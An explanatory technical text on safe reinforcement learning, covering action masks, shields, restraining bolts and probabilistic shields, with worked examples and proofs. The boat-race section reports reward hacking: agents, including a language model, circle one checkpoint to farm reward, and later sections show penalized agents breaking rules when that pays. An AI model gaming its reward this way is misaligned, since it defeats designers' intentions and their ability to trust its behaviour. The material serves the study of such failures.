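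Some environments have an action that is always safe. In *Exposure-Aware Informative Path Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several agents move through a shared space, and a mask excludes moves into another agent's current position. Each agent can always wait, so the mask always leaves it at least one action. The clinic assistant can also wait, but the tank's controller has no action that is always safe, because water flows whatever the controller does.

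### The boat race

The boat race comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small environments for testing safety problems. Each has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. In the boat race, eight cells form a ring around a wall, with a checkpoint in the middle of each side. The boat starts in a corner. Every step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering a checkpoint clockwise adds 3. The hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise moves, so it is highest for a boat that keeps circling clockwise.

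A boat can also collect the reward by entering one checkpoint, backing out and entering it again. Each entry brings 3 − 1 = 2 and each step back costs 1. A boat doing laps gets 2 for entering a checkpoint and then −1 for moving on to the next corner. The two behaviours therefore earn the same sequence of rewards, 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on:

| Behaviour for 100 steps | Visible reward | Hidden score |
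|---|---|---|
| Clockwise laps | 50 | 100 |
| On and off one checkpoint | 50 | 0 |

The visible reward doesn't favor laps, however long the agent trains and whatever the discount factor. Agents probably settle on the shuttle because they discover a loop of two cells sooner than a loop of eight. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed boats that didn't exploit the reward for another purpose, and trained them on the hidden score because an agent trained on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that a language model, GPT-5-Mini, also exploits the reward in a text version of the game, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completes a lap.

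Varricchione and colleagues ruled out the shuttle with a mask. The propositions *north*, *east*, *south* and *west* are true at a step when the boat moves onto the checkpoint of that name. The formula for moving west is

φ(move west) = ¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east),

which is true if the last checkpoint was the south or the east one. The other three formulas follow the same pattern. After the north checkpoint, for instance, the boat may move only east or south, so it can't back out to the west.

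Q-learning agents were trained with and without the mask, in 10 runs of 200,000 steps each. The rate of random exploration fell from 100% to 1% over the first 100,000 steps. The median agent with the mask learned to complete laps and reached the best possible score of 100. The median agent without it scored 0, because it moved back and forth over a single checkpoint.

The experiment shows that a mask can remove an exploit without any change to the reward. It is weak evidence for the value of memory, though, because a mask on positions alone would do the same job:

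| Cells | Permitted move |
|---|---|
| Top left corner and north checkpoint | east |
| Top right corner and east checkpoint | south |
| Bottom right corner and south checkpoint | west |
| Bottom left corner and west checkpoint | north |

The task is also easy once the mask is in place. In each cell, the "since" formulas permit the clockwise move and one move into a wall, so the agent only has to learn not to run into walls. The mask needs memory if its sensors detect less than the agent's, for example if they register only when the boat passes a checkpoint. It then can't distinguish one corner from another by its sensors alone, so it has to store which checkpoint the boat passed last.

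The state-only mask also avoids a problem at the start. On the board printed in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the boat starts in the top left corner, before it has passed any checkpoint. A "since" formula is false until its second part has been true, so all four formulas are false at the first step. Taken literally, they permit no action. The boats in the experiment did move, so the software presumably treats the start differently. One simple solution is to make *west* true at the first step, as if the boat had just come from the west checkpoint. The mask then permits the correct move, east.

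### Several agents at once

Varricchione and colleagues named multi-agent systems and continuous actions as the next steps for their method. Luchi's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), extends the method to multi-agent systems. It starts with a central mask with past-time formulas for joint actions (one action per agent). An algorithm then splits this mask into individual masks that the agents can use without communicating, and Luchi proves that these preserve the central mask's safety guarantee.

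Splitting a mask can make it less permissive. Suppose two robots share a door wide enough for one, and each can go or wait. The central mask forbids only both going at once. If each robot has a fixed list of permitted actions and can't see the other's choice, at least one must never be allowed to go, because otherwise both might go at once.

A condition on the past can make two robots take turns through a door without communicating, provided both can observe who passes. Let *pass₁* be true when the first robot passes through the door, and *pass₂* when the second does. The first robot may go only if ¬pass₁ S pass₂ is true, which means that the second robot was the last to pass. The second may go only if the formula is false. But if the second robot never passes, the first waits forever, which a safety rule does not forbid.

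*Exposure-Aware Informative Path Planning* instead has the agents choose one after another in a random order, each from the actions that remain after the earlier choices. At the door, either robot could go first, and the other would then have to wait. This method keeps every permitted combination possible, but each agent's mask has to account for the earlier agents' choices.

Two other papers distribute shields instead of masks. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with agents that can't communicate and each see only part of the situation. It builds a global shield, then gives each agent a local one that tracks every state the global shield could be in, given what that agent has observed. The paper illustrates the method with a simplified multi-agent path-finding problem. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent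 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the desired behaviour of the whole group in the safety part of LTL and gives each agent local obligations, which may mention only a fixed set of propositions chosen for that agent.

All of these methods assume that evaluating a mask takes little effort compared with taking an action. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) considers problems where this assumption fails. In civil engineering, for example, an action might refine the design of a structure, and checking whether the new design meets its requirements may take extensive simulations. The learner then has to discover the mask as it goes. The paper argues that the learner should not treat permissibility as another part of a noisy reward, because a single check settles whether an action is permitted, while estimating an average reward takes many samples.

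## Rewards and penalties in place of prohibitions

A monitor can also influence an agent without blocking any of its actions. It reads the trace as before, but adds a bonus to the agent's reward when the agent keeps a rule, or subtracts a penalty when the agent breaks one. The agent then follows the rule only to the extent that doing so increases its total reward.

### The restraining bolt

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, named their version of this method after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. They also presented it at the AAAI conference in *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020). The agent has its own state and its own reward. A separate authority has its own propositions, which the agent can't see, and a list of temporal formulas φᵢ, each with a reward rᵢ. One step goes as follows:

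1. The agent acts. Its sensors produce the new state s′, and the bolt's sensors produce the authority's propositions.
2. The bolt updates one automaton for each formula.
3. For every automaton now in an accepting state, the bolt adds rᵢ to the agent's ordinary reward.
4. The bolt passes the automata's states to the agent, but not the propositions.
5. The agent learns from the total reward on the product process.

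The authority only needs a rough idea of how large the agent's ordinary rewards are, so that it can make its own rewards large enough to matter. It doesn't need to know how the agent works or how the environment behaves. De Giacomo and colleagues put the same bolt on two agents playing the video game Breakout, one that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot. Both learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

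Their main theorem is that the best policy needs no memory beyond the agent's state and the automata's states. Like the theorem about masks, this holds only if nothing hidden from the learner helps predict the next step. The printed proof uses this assumption without stating it. For example, if the rule forbids reading during a backup and a backup runs at every other step, the clinic assistant may have to count steps to avoid the backups.

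The theorem is about the policy that maximizes total reward, and that policy may still break the rules. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee compliance during or after training.

### When breaking the rule still pays

Suppose the clinic assistant receives a reward of 10 for reading a record, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and nobody is logged in, but the user will log in three steps from now. The assistant gets 10 minus the penalty if it reads the record immediately, and 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 if it waits for the user to log in.

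With a fine of 2, reading immediately is worth 8, so the best policy breaks the rule, and more training will only make the assistant more certain to do so. The two options tie at a fine of 10 − 7.29 = 2.71. Above that, the assistant waits. The threshold depends on how long it would have to wait:

| Steps until the login | Value of waiting | Smallest effective fine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.29 | just above 2.71 |
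| 20 | 1.22 | just above 8.78 |
| no login ever | 0 | just above 10 |

With a fine of 5, the assistant follows the rule when the login is three steps away and breaks it when the login is 20 steps away. If the clinic raises the reward for reading to 100, all three thresholds rise tenfold. A mask would forbid reading early in every row, whatever the rewards.

Rewarding compliance instead of penalizing violations can make matters worse. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, describe a merchant who earns 50 points for each resource collected and 100 for each one delivered to market. A rule forbids cutting wood, and the restraining bolt gives a bonus at every step at which the merchant hasn't broken it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bonus must exceed 103.1 to keep the merchant from cutting wood. But no bonus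 that large will work, because at 60.0 or above the merchant does better by lingering in a dangerous area and collecting bonuses there.

A penalty for cutting wood solves this problem. It also has to exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit here because the agent no longer gains anything by lingering. For this reason, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the bonuses with penalties.

Large penalties can also discourage agents from acting. *NormGym* (2026) tested agents that had to reach goals while following norms they had not been told. Without penalties, agents with one type of network completed the task in 100% of episodes on a familiar layout. With a penalty of 20 per norm violation and 5 per collision, they completed it in only 10.7%. The share of episodes in which they both completed the task and followed the norm barely rose, from 6.7% to 8.0%. The agents often waited, which avoided penalties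 but made no progress toward the goal. They also lacked the state of the rule's automaton, which a restraining bolt would have given them.

A designer can also calculate the fines. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan rank the rules by importance and compute the smallest fines that make the agent minimize violations of the first rule, then of the second, and so on. Violations in the distant future still count for less. In one test, the merchant's first duty was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The algorithm set fines of 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important rule got the smaller fine, probably because the merchant also earns money at the market, so a smaller fine is enough to make it go there. The trained merchant crossed the one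 dangerous area on the way to market and avoided a second, although the route through the second offered more resources.

This calculation took about two and a half hours for a small grid world, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of states. It also uses a form of value iteration that requires the environment's transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model after all.

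*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) avoids having to set the size of a fine by keeping violations separate from rewards. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. In one version, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains, the agent takes the most rewarding of the actions with the fewest expected violations. Under this version, the clinic assistant would wait in all three rows of the table, but it would still have to break the rule during training to learn which actions lead to violations.

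### Fines and masks at the cocktail party

Varricchione and colleagues compared a robot with a restraining bolt to one with their mask at the party with four guests. Both used the same learning algorithm, in 10 runs of 4,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each. The robot with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times per run, or about once every 24 episodes. It also had more actions to choose from, took longer to learn to complete its serving tasks, and had a lower median reward than the robot with the mask.

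The 164.5 violations show that a bolt doesn't stop an agent from breaking the rules while it is learning. They are much weaker evidence about the trained robot, because its exploration rate stayed at 20% throughout. Even a robot that had learned the rules perfectly would have kept choosing random actions and sometimes served the wrong guest. The paper gives no separate count for the finished policy with exploration switched off. The masked robot couldn't break the rules as long as the mask's information was correct, so the experiment tested how fast it learned.

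In De Giacomo and colleagues' original party example, the robot had to serve each of two guests exactly one drink and one snack. It learned a policy that did this after about a minute of simulation. A mask alone couldn't enforce this requirement, because it can prevent a second drink but can't make the robot serve the first.

### Goals that blocking cannot enforce

The best argument for using rewards is that they let an agent pursue liveness goals, such as "every guest eventually gets a drink". Learning from rewards also requires no abstraction of the environment, so it is an option where nobody can build a shield. If a violation is unavoidable, a penalized agent can still choose the violation with the smallest penalty, or follow a further rule about what to do afterwards, whereas a mask may leave it with no action.

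Discounted rewards don't capture the meaning of "always" and "eventually". Under an "always" rule, a violation at step 100 is as bad as one at step 1. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 at step 100 is worth less than 0.03 at the start, so an agent will accept it in exchange for a single point now.

For goals of the form "always eventually", such as returning to a charging station again and again forever, discounting can favor the wrong policy even without any competing reward. The usual approach is to pay 1 whenever the rule's Büchi automaton visits an accepting state, since a run satisfies the rule if it makes infinitely many such visits. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two options:

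- Option A always works and visits the accepting state every second step. Its value is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).
- Option B visits it at every step with probability α, and otherwise fails forever. Its value is α/(1 − γ).

B has the higher value whenever α > 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, A has a value of 5.3 and B has a value of 6, so the agent chooses B and fails 40% of the time, although A never fails. Raising γ doesn't help, because it lowers the threshold towards one half.

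Their solution, eventual discounting, discounts by the number of visits instead of the number of steps. The first visit counts 1, the second γ and the third γ², however much time passes between them. A is then worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and B is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent chooses A. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the best policy under this scheme satisfies the rule with a probability within 2 log(1/γ) × O of the highest possible. O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that ultimately fail. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points. One drawback is that the scheme doesn't reward speed, since a visit after a million steps counts as much as a visit after ten.

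### Why no amount of experience guarantees success

The bound on eventual discounting applies to the best policy under that scheme, which the agent still has to find. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most LTL formulas, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of experience.

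One standard definition of successful learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The algorithm must meet both requirements in every environment.

Their counterexample is like a room with two levers. At each step, the agent has to pull one. One lever opens the exit with a small probability p, and the other locks the agent in forever with the same probability. Otherwise, nothing happens. The agent's goal is to get out eventually, but it doesn't know which lever is which. Its probability of getting out is 1 if it always pulls the exit lever and 0 if it always pulls the other.

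Until something happens, the agent can only guess. If p is the chance that something happens on a single pull, the chance that it happens at least once in N pulls is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To choose correctly with 90% confidence, the agent needs at least log(0.2)/log(1 − p) pulls, which is 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The designer doesn't know p, and any N the designer picks will be far too small for some values of p.

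The same example applies to the safety rule "never get locked in", so the problem isn't confined to liveness. Shielding doesn't solve it either, because if the shield's abstraction allows for both possibilities, neither lever is safe and no shield exists.

Yang and colleagues prove that the learnable formulas are exactly those whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. An example is "Don't get locked in during the first 100 steps." If p is one in a million, even the wrong lever breaks this rule with a probability of only about 0.01%, so a wrong guess hardly matters. If p is large, the agent soon finds out which lever is which. Without a deadline, an agent that keeps pulling the wrong lever is certain to get locked in eventually, even if p is tiny.

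The theorem doesn't imply that learning usually fails. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, existing algorithms found good policies once they had enough samples, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. A designer can recover a guarantee by adding a deadline to the rule or supplying a lower limit on the environment's transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues also conjecture that discounted versions of LTL objectives are learnable, but a discounted version may have a different best policy from the original rule, as in the charging example.

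### Rewarding progress towards the goal

In many tasks, the agent has an ordinary reward as well as a rule. The ideal policy then earns the most reward among those most likely to satisfy the rule. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) combine the two goals into a single quantity to maximize, R + λV, in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*. R is the expected discounted reward, V is the value of the accepting visits under eventual discounting, and λ is a weight that, like the size of a fine, sets how much the rule matters relative to the reward.

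They prove that the best policy also maximizes V if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. Here ε is the gap in V between the best policies and all others. Ignoring the rule can gain at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in ordinary reward, and it costs at least λε. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a weight above 1,000 is enough. Designers rarely know ε, however, and it may be zero, so Shah and colleagues find a suitable λ by trial and error.

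Even with a good λ, the agent may never discover the reward for satisfying the rule. In one test, it has to visit a red, a green and a yellow area repeatedly while avoiding a blue one, and small purple areas give a bonus. An agent that explores at random soon finds the bonuses but seldom completes a round of the three areas. Cycle experience replay therefore also rewards partial progress. It lists the routes through the automaton that lead to an accepting state, and after each attempt it gives credit along the route on which the agent got furthest. An agent that has reached red and green but not yellow gets two thirds of the credit for a round. Each stage earns credit only once per round, so the agent can't get more by repeating it.

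The table shows the average number of accepting visits and the ordinary reward in three simulated environments:

| Method | Coloured areas | Wheeled robot visiting zones | Robot pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle experience replay | 2.0 visits, reward 45 | 1.8 visits, reward −28 | 2.6 visits, reward 30 |
| Method of Voloshin and colleagues | 0 visits, reward 103 | 0 visits, reward −4 | 0 visits, reward 119 |
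| The same, without the ordinary reward | 0.8 visits, reward 31 | 0 visits, reward −3 | 0.6 visits, reward 13 |

The agents in the second row had learned to collect ordinary rewards and ignore the rule. In the first environment, λ had the same kind of threshold as the fine in the clinic. With weights of 100 and 200, the agent made no accepting visits, while with 300 and 400 it made about two per run. These figures count completed rounds, so they don't show how often an agent entered the blue area. Two rounds are also far too few to show that the agent would continue forever.

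### Learning a safety filter along with the goals

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) handles the safety and liveness parts of a rule separately. For each state of the rule's automaton, the program identifies the conditions that would make success impossible, which become safety constraints, and those that would bring the agent closer to success, which become goals. Both can change as the task proceeds. For instance, an area may be off limits only until the robot reaches its first goal.

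The agent learns one estimate of future reward and another of the lowest safety margin it will have from now on. A negative margin means a violation. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated lowest margin is above zero. Because the second estimate is a minimum instead of a sum, a single violation is enough to make it negative. The algorithm also moves the discount factor for this estimate towards 1 during training, so that distant violations count as much as near ones. To learn about goals faster, it reuses failed attempts by treating wherever the agent ended up as the goal.

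Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. One competing method, the logical options framework, trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 for every step in violation. The other uses reward machines, which are automata that pay out rewards, and ends the attempt at the first violation. The table gives the range of success rates across the three robots:

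| Task | Automaton-constrained Q-learning | Logical options | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in a fixed order | 84–100% | 91–99% | 0–1% |
| One goal and a forbidden area | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Two goals and an area forbidden until the first is reached | 60–98% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Two goals in an endless loop and a forbidden area | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty of 1,000 did not make the agent reliably safe in these tests. When Manganaris and colleagues had the agent estimate violations with a discounted sum of costs instead of the minimum, average success on the tasks with safety constraints fell from 75% to 5%. For the endless loop, success meant at least one full round without a violation in 1,000 steps, since no finite test can confirm that the agent would continue safely forever.

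The learned filter resembles a shield, but it relies on the agent's estimates, which are unreliable early in training. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values in finite environments, but only in the limit of infinite training, which is consistent with the impossibility result. They therefore let the agent make its mistakes in simulation. They trained a robot arm's policy in a simulated copy of a storage cabinet, where the arm had to reach three points without touching the walls or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs and then ran successfully on the real arm.

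## Limits on the probability of a violation

Some tasks carry a risk whatever the agent does. Könighofer and colleagues note that a drone can't rule out a collision if other aircraft behave erratically, and that sensors and actuators occasionally fail. In a safety game, the environment can choose the collision or the failure, so the algorithm removes the starting position and no shield exists. Even where a risk-free policy exists, a shield that forbids every risk may block nearly everything else. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested such a shield on a small slippery grid with a pit. It permitted only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained for reward alone.

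Tolerating a little risk can change the result considerably. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps made the drone fly around the buildings. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. With either of these shields, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

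### A limit in place of a prohibition

Under the weaker guarantee, a policy is safe if the probability that a run under it reaches a bad state is at most a set limit, ν. For a temporal-logic rule, the bad states are the pairs in the product process whose monitor has recorded a violation. Setting ν = 0 gives the guarantee of an ordinary shield.

Enforcing a limit requires the environment's transition probabilities, and the proofs about these shields assume that the designer knows them exactly. A program first calculates the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from each state s, written m(s). It is 1 in a bad state. In every other state, it is the risk of the safest action, where

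risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′), summed over all next states s′.

TempestPy calculates this measure of risk, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the action.

The limit applies to a single run. With ν = 0.01, an agent whose probability of a violation equals the limit in each of 100 training episodes has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one violation. If an agent keeps running with a constant risk per step, even a tiny one, a violation eventually becomes almost certain. Könighofer and colleagues therefore count only violations within the next h steps, where h could be the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

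### Comparing each action with the safest one

The best-known probabilistic shield comes from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their δ-shield permits an action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ m(s).

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, it may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0, it may take any action. The threshold is relative because in some states every action is dangerous. As *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* explains, a relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, whereas a fixed one might leave it none.

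The δ-shield improved agents' results in the first tests. Jansen and colleagues trained agents to play Pac-Man for 300 episodes, with and without a shield that looked ten steps ahead. On a small board with one ghost, agents won 84% of these episodes with the shield and 4% without it. On the largest board, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game, though the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. Ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. In a simulated warehouse, a fork-lift truck had to deliver packages without hitting other trucks. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

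These are large improvements over having no shield, but they don't show that the shield keeps violations below a chosen limit. The formula doesn't contain ν. Where a risk-free action exists, m(s) = 0, so for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action with a risk above zero, even a risk of one in a billion. An additive version avoids this by allowing actions whose risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount.

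### How small risks add up

A small example from Heck and colleagues shows the more serious problem. Its numbers fit a drone that has to pass two buildings and then land. At each building, it can take a shortcut, where it crashes with probability 0.1, or a risk-free detour. The landing fails with probability 0.1 whatever the drone does. The limit is ν = 0.2.

| Route | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
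| Two detours | 0.1 |
| One shortcut and one detour | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Two shortcuts | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

The drone may therefore take one shortcut but not both. At the first building, the shortcut has a risk of 0.19, because the calculation assumes a detour at the second building. The detour has a risk of 0.1. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits the shortcut because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, which is less than 0.1. At the second building, the two risks are again 0.19 and 0.1, so the shield permits the second shortcut too. Out of 1,000 flights that take both shortcuts, about 271 will end in a crash, although the limit allows only 200.

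Tuning δ doesn't solve this, because no value makes the shield permit exactly one of the two shortcuts. The shield blocks both when δ is above 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and permits both otherwise.

A fixed threshold like TempestPy's fails in the same way. If the threshold is set at the limit of 0.2, the shield permits the second shortcut, which has a risk of 0.19, whether or not the drone took the first one.

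Jansen and colleagues, who invented these shields, acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. They considered calculating each action's risk on the assumption that the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. This would give a real guarantee, but it could leave the agent with no permitted actions, or too few to be useful.

Könighofer and colleagues also argue against counting past risks, because a shield that counts them blocks actions over dangers the agent has already survived. Once the drone has passed the first building, its position and its chance of surviving the rest of the flight are the same whichever way it went. They add that policies that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

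This is a reasonable way to make the next decision, but it no longer limits the risk over the whole flight. An operator who has promised that at most one flight in five will crash has to count the risk of the first shortcut, even on flights that survived it. Practical shields still tend to ignore past risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out to keep the calculation tractable.

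### Permission depends on the risks already taken

The drone at the second building is another case of two histories that end in the same state. To stay within the limit, a shield has to block the second shortcut if the drone already took one, but can permit it if the drone took a detour. A mask that depends only on the state can't do both, even though the rule itself, "don't crash", needs no memory. The rule's monitor doesn't help either, because it records only whether a crash has happened, and neither history contains one.

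A record of past actions isn't always enough to determine a policy's probability of a violation. Suppose the drone's policy is to toss a fair coin at the first building to choose between the shortcut and the detour. The policy's overall crash probability includes half the risk of the shortcut, even on flights where the coin picks the detour. Heck and colleagues therefore define a history to include both the agent's actions and the probabilities with which it chose them.

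### The impossibility theorem

An ordinary shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with one that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit on the probability of a violation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both properties.

Their example has five states and a limit of 0.5. From the starting state, chance sends the agent to room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has two exits. One leads to a harmless final state, and the other leads to a bad state with certainty. Three policies are enough for the proof:

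| Policy | Exit taken in room A | Exit taken in room B | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | harmless | 0.5 |
| 2 | harmless | bad | 0.5 |
| 3 | bad | bad | 1 |

The shield must leave policies 1 and 2 unchanged because they are safe, but it must change policy 3, which is unsafe, in at least one room.

- If the shield blocks the bad exit in room A, it also blocks it for policy 1. The two policies have behaved identically up to that moment, so the shield can't tell them apart.
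- If the shield permits the bad exit in room A, it has to block the one in room B. It then also blocks policy 2, which has behaved exactly like policy 3 on the way to room B.

In both cases, the shield interferes with a safe policy.

A policy's violation probability depends on what it would do in both rooms, but each run visits only one. More memory doesn't help, because the run's history doesn't include what the agent would have done if chance had sent it to the other room.

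A limit of 0 removes the problem, because an exit that leads to a bad state is then forbidden in either room, whatever the agent would do in the other one.

The theorem assumes that the shield doesn't know the agent's policy. A program that could read the whole policy before the run could calculate the policy's probability of a violation and intervene only if necessary. But a learning agent's policy keeps changing, and shields are attractive partly because they work with any agent. Making the agent reveal part of its plan is another way to avoid the theorem's limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a method in which the agent has to declare before each step how it will divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states.

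### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that observes only one path has to assume something about the others. Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every path other than the one it is on. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (risk(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ)).

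Here hₖ is the path up to step k, Pr(hₖ) is its probability, sₖ is the state it ends in, and dₖ is the agent's choice there. The choice can be a single action or a random mixture of actions, whose risk is the average of its actions' risks. The budget is ν − m(s₀), the limit minus the lowest violation probability achievable from the start. If a choice would push the total over the budget, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

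For the drone, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Tossing a coin at the first building has a risk of 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is within the budget, so the shield permits the coin toss.

Heck and colleagues stop the calculation there, but the next step shows what optimism costs. Suppose the drone always takes the shortcut at the second building. This adds 0.09 to its risk, weighted by the probability of the path that led there:

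| Path to the second building | Probability of the path | Risk added by the second shortcut | Total incurred risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 | 0.0855 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 | 0.09 |

Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield permits the second shortcut on both paths. But the true crash probability is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, which is above the limit. Each path's total leaves out the drone's risk on the other path.

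The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on all other paths and in the future. It starts from the highest violation probability that any policy could produce, which is 0.271 for the drone. The agent's choices must reduce this by 0.071 to meet the limit of 0.2. Until they have done so, the agent may take only the safest actions.

The coin toss lowers the highest possible crash probability to 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. This reduction of 0.0405 is less than the required 0.071, so the pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss and makes the drone take the detour. A certain detour reduces the probability by 0.081, which is enough to allow any choice at the second building. The drone could also randomize at the first building, as long as it took the detour with a probability of at least 0.071/0.081, or about 88%.

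This shield keeps every policy within the limit, but it also blocks some safe policies. A drone that planned to take the shortcut at the first building and the detour at the second would crash with probability 0.19, which is within the limit. The pessimistic shield still blocks the first shortcut, because the drone might also take the second.

Each shield has one of the two ideal properties and a weaker form of the other. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but for each path it guarantees only that some safe policy could have made the same choices. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, and it intervenes only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far.

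In the two-room example, the optimistic shield permits both bad exits, so the violation probability can be 1, twice the limit. The pessimistic shield permits neither, so the probability is 0 and the agent can't take any of the risk it is allowed.

### Saturated shields

A better compromise for the two rooms would be a shield that permits the bad exit in room A and blocks it in room B. Every policy would then be safe, and policy 1 could run unchanged. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it makes every policy safe and no other safe shield permits all the policies it permits and at least one more.

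There are usually many saturated shields. For the two rooms, one permits the bad exit only in A, and another permits it only in B. Others let the agent take the bad exit with a probability of up to p in room A and up to 1 − p in room B, for any p between 0 and 1. The highest violation probability is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, which equals the limit.

In ordinary shielding, where the agent must never break the rule, an algorithm can find the single most permissive shield from the rule and the model. Under a probability limit, somebody also has to decide where the agent may take the permitted risk, because the rule and the model don't determine that. A bad exit that saves an hour in room A may be worth more than one that saves a minute in room B, but this difference is in the rewards, which the shield doesn't use.

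Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, and that every saturated shield permits at least everything the pessimistic shield does. However, the general proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory under which certain objects exist even if there is no known way to construct them, and it gives no algorithm for computing a saturated shield.

### Building a shield from the agent's own choices

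Instead of computing a saturated shield directly, Heck and colleagues build up a safe shield from examples of what the agent wants to do:

1. Start with the shield that permits only the safest actions in each state.
2. Take a history and the choice the agent proposed after it, for example from a log. Provisionally permit this choice, together with the choices that led up to it.
3. Calculate the highest violation probability that any policy could now reach under the shield.
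4. If it is at most ν, keep the addition. Otherwise, discard it. Then move on to the next example.

The shield is safe after every round. Heck and colleagues prove that its decisions on all the examples it has processed agree with those of some saturated shield.

The order of the examples determines which choices the shield keeps. If the log of the agent in the two rooms begins with the bad exit in A, the shield keeps that exit, and the worst-case probability of a violation rises to 0.5. Adding the bad exit in B would raise it to 1, so the shield rejects that exit from then on. A trivial choice early in the log can therefore use up the allowed risk and cause the shield to reject a valuable choice later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early examples with another shield to reduce this problem.

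The method also works without an existing log. In the first episode, the agent may take only the safest actions, but the program records the choices the agent proposes. For the next episode, the program expands the shield to permit as many of those choices as the limit allows. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next episode on.

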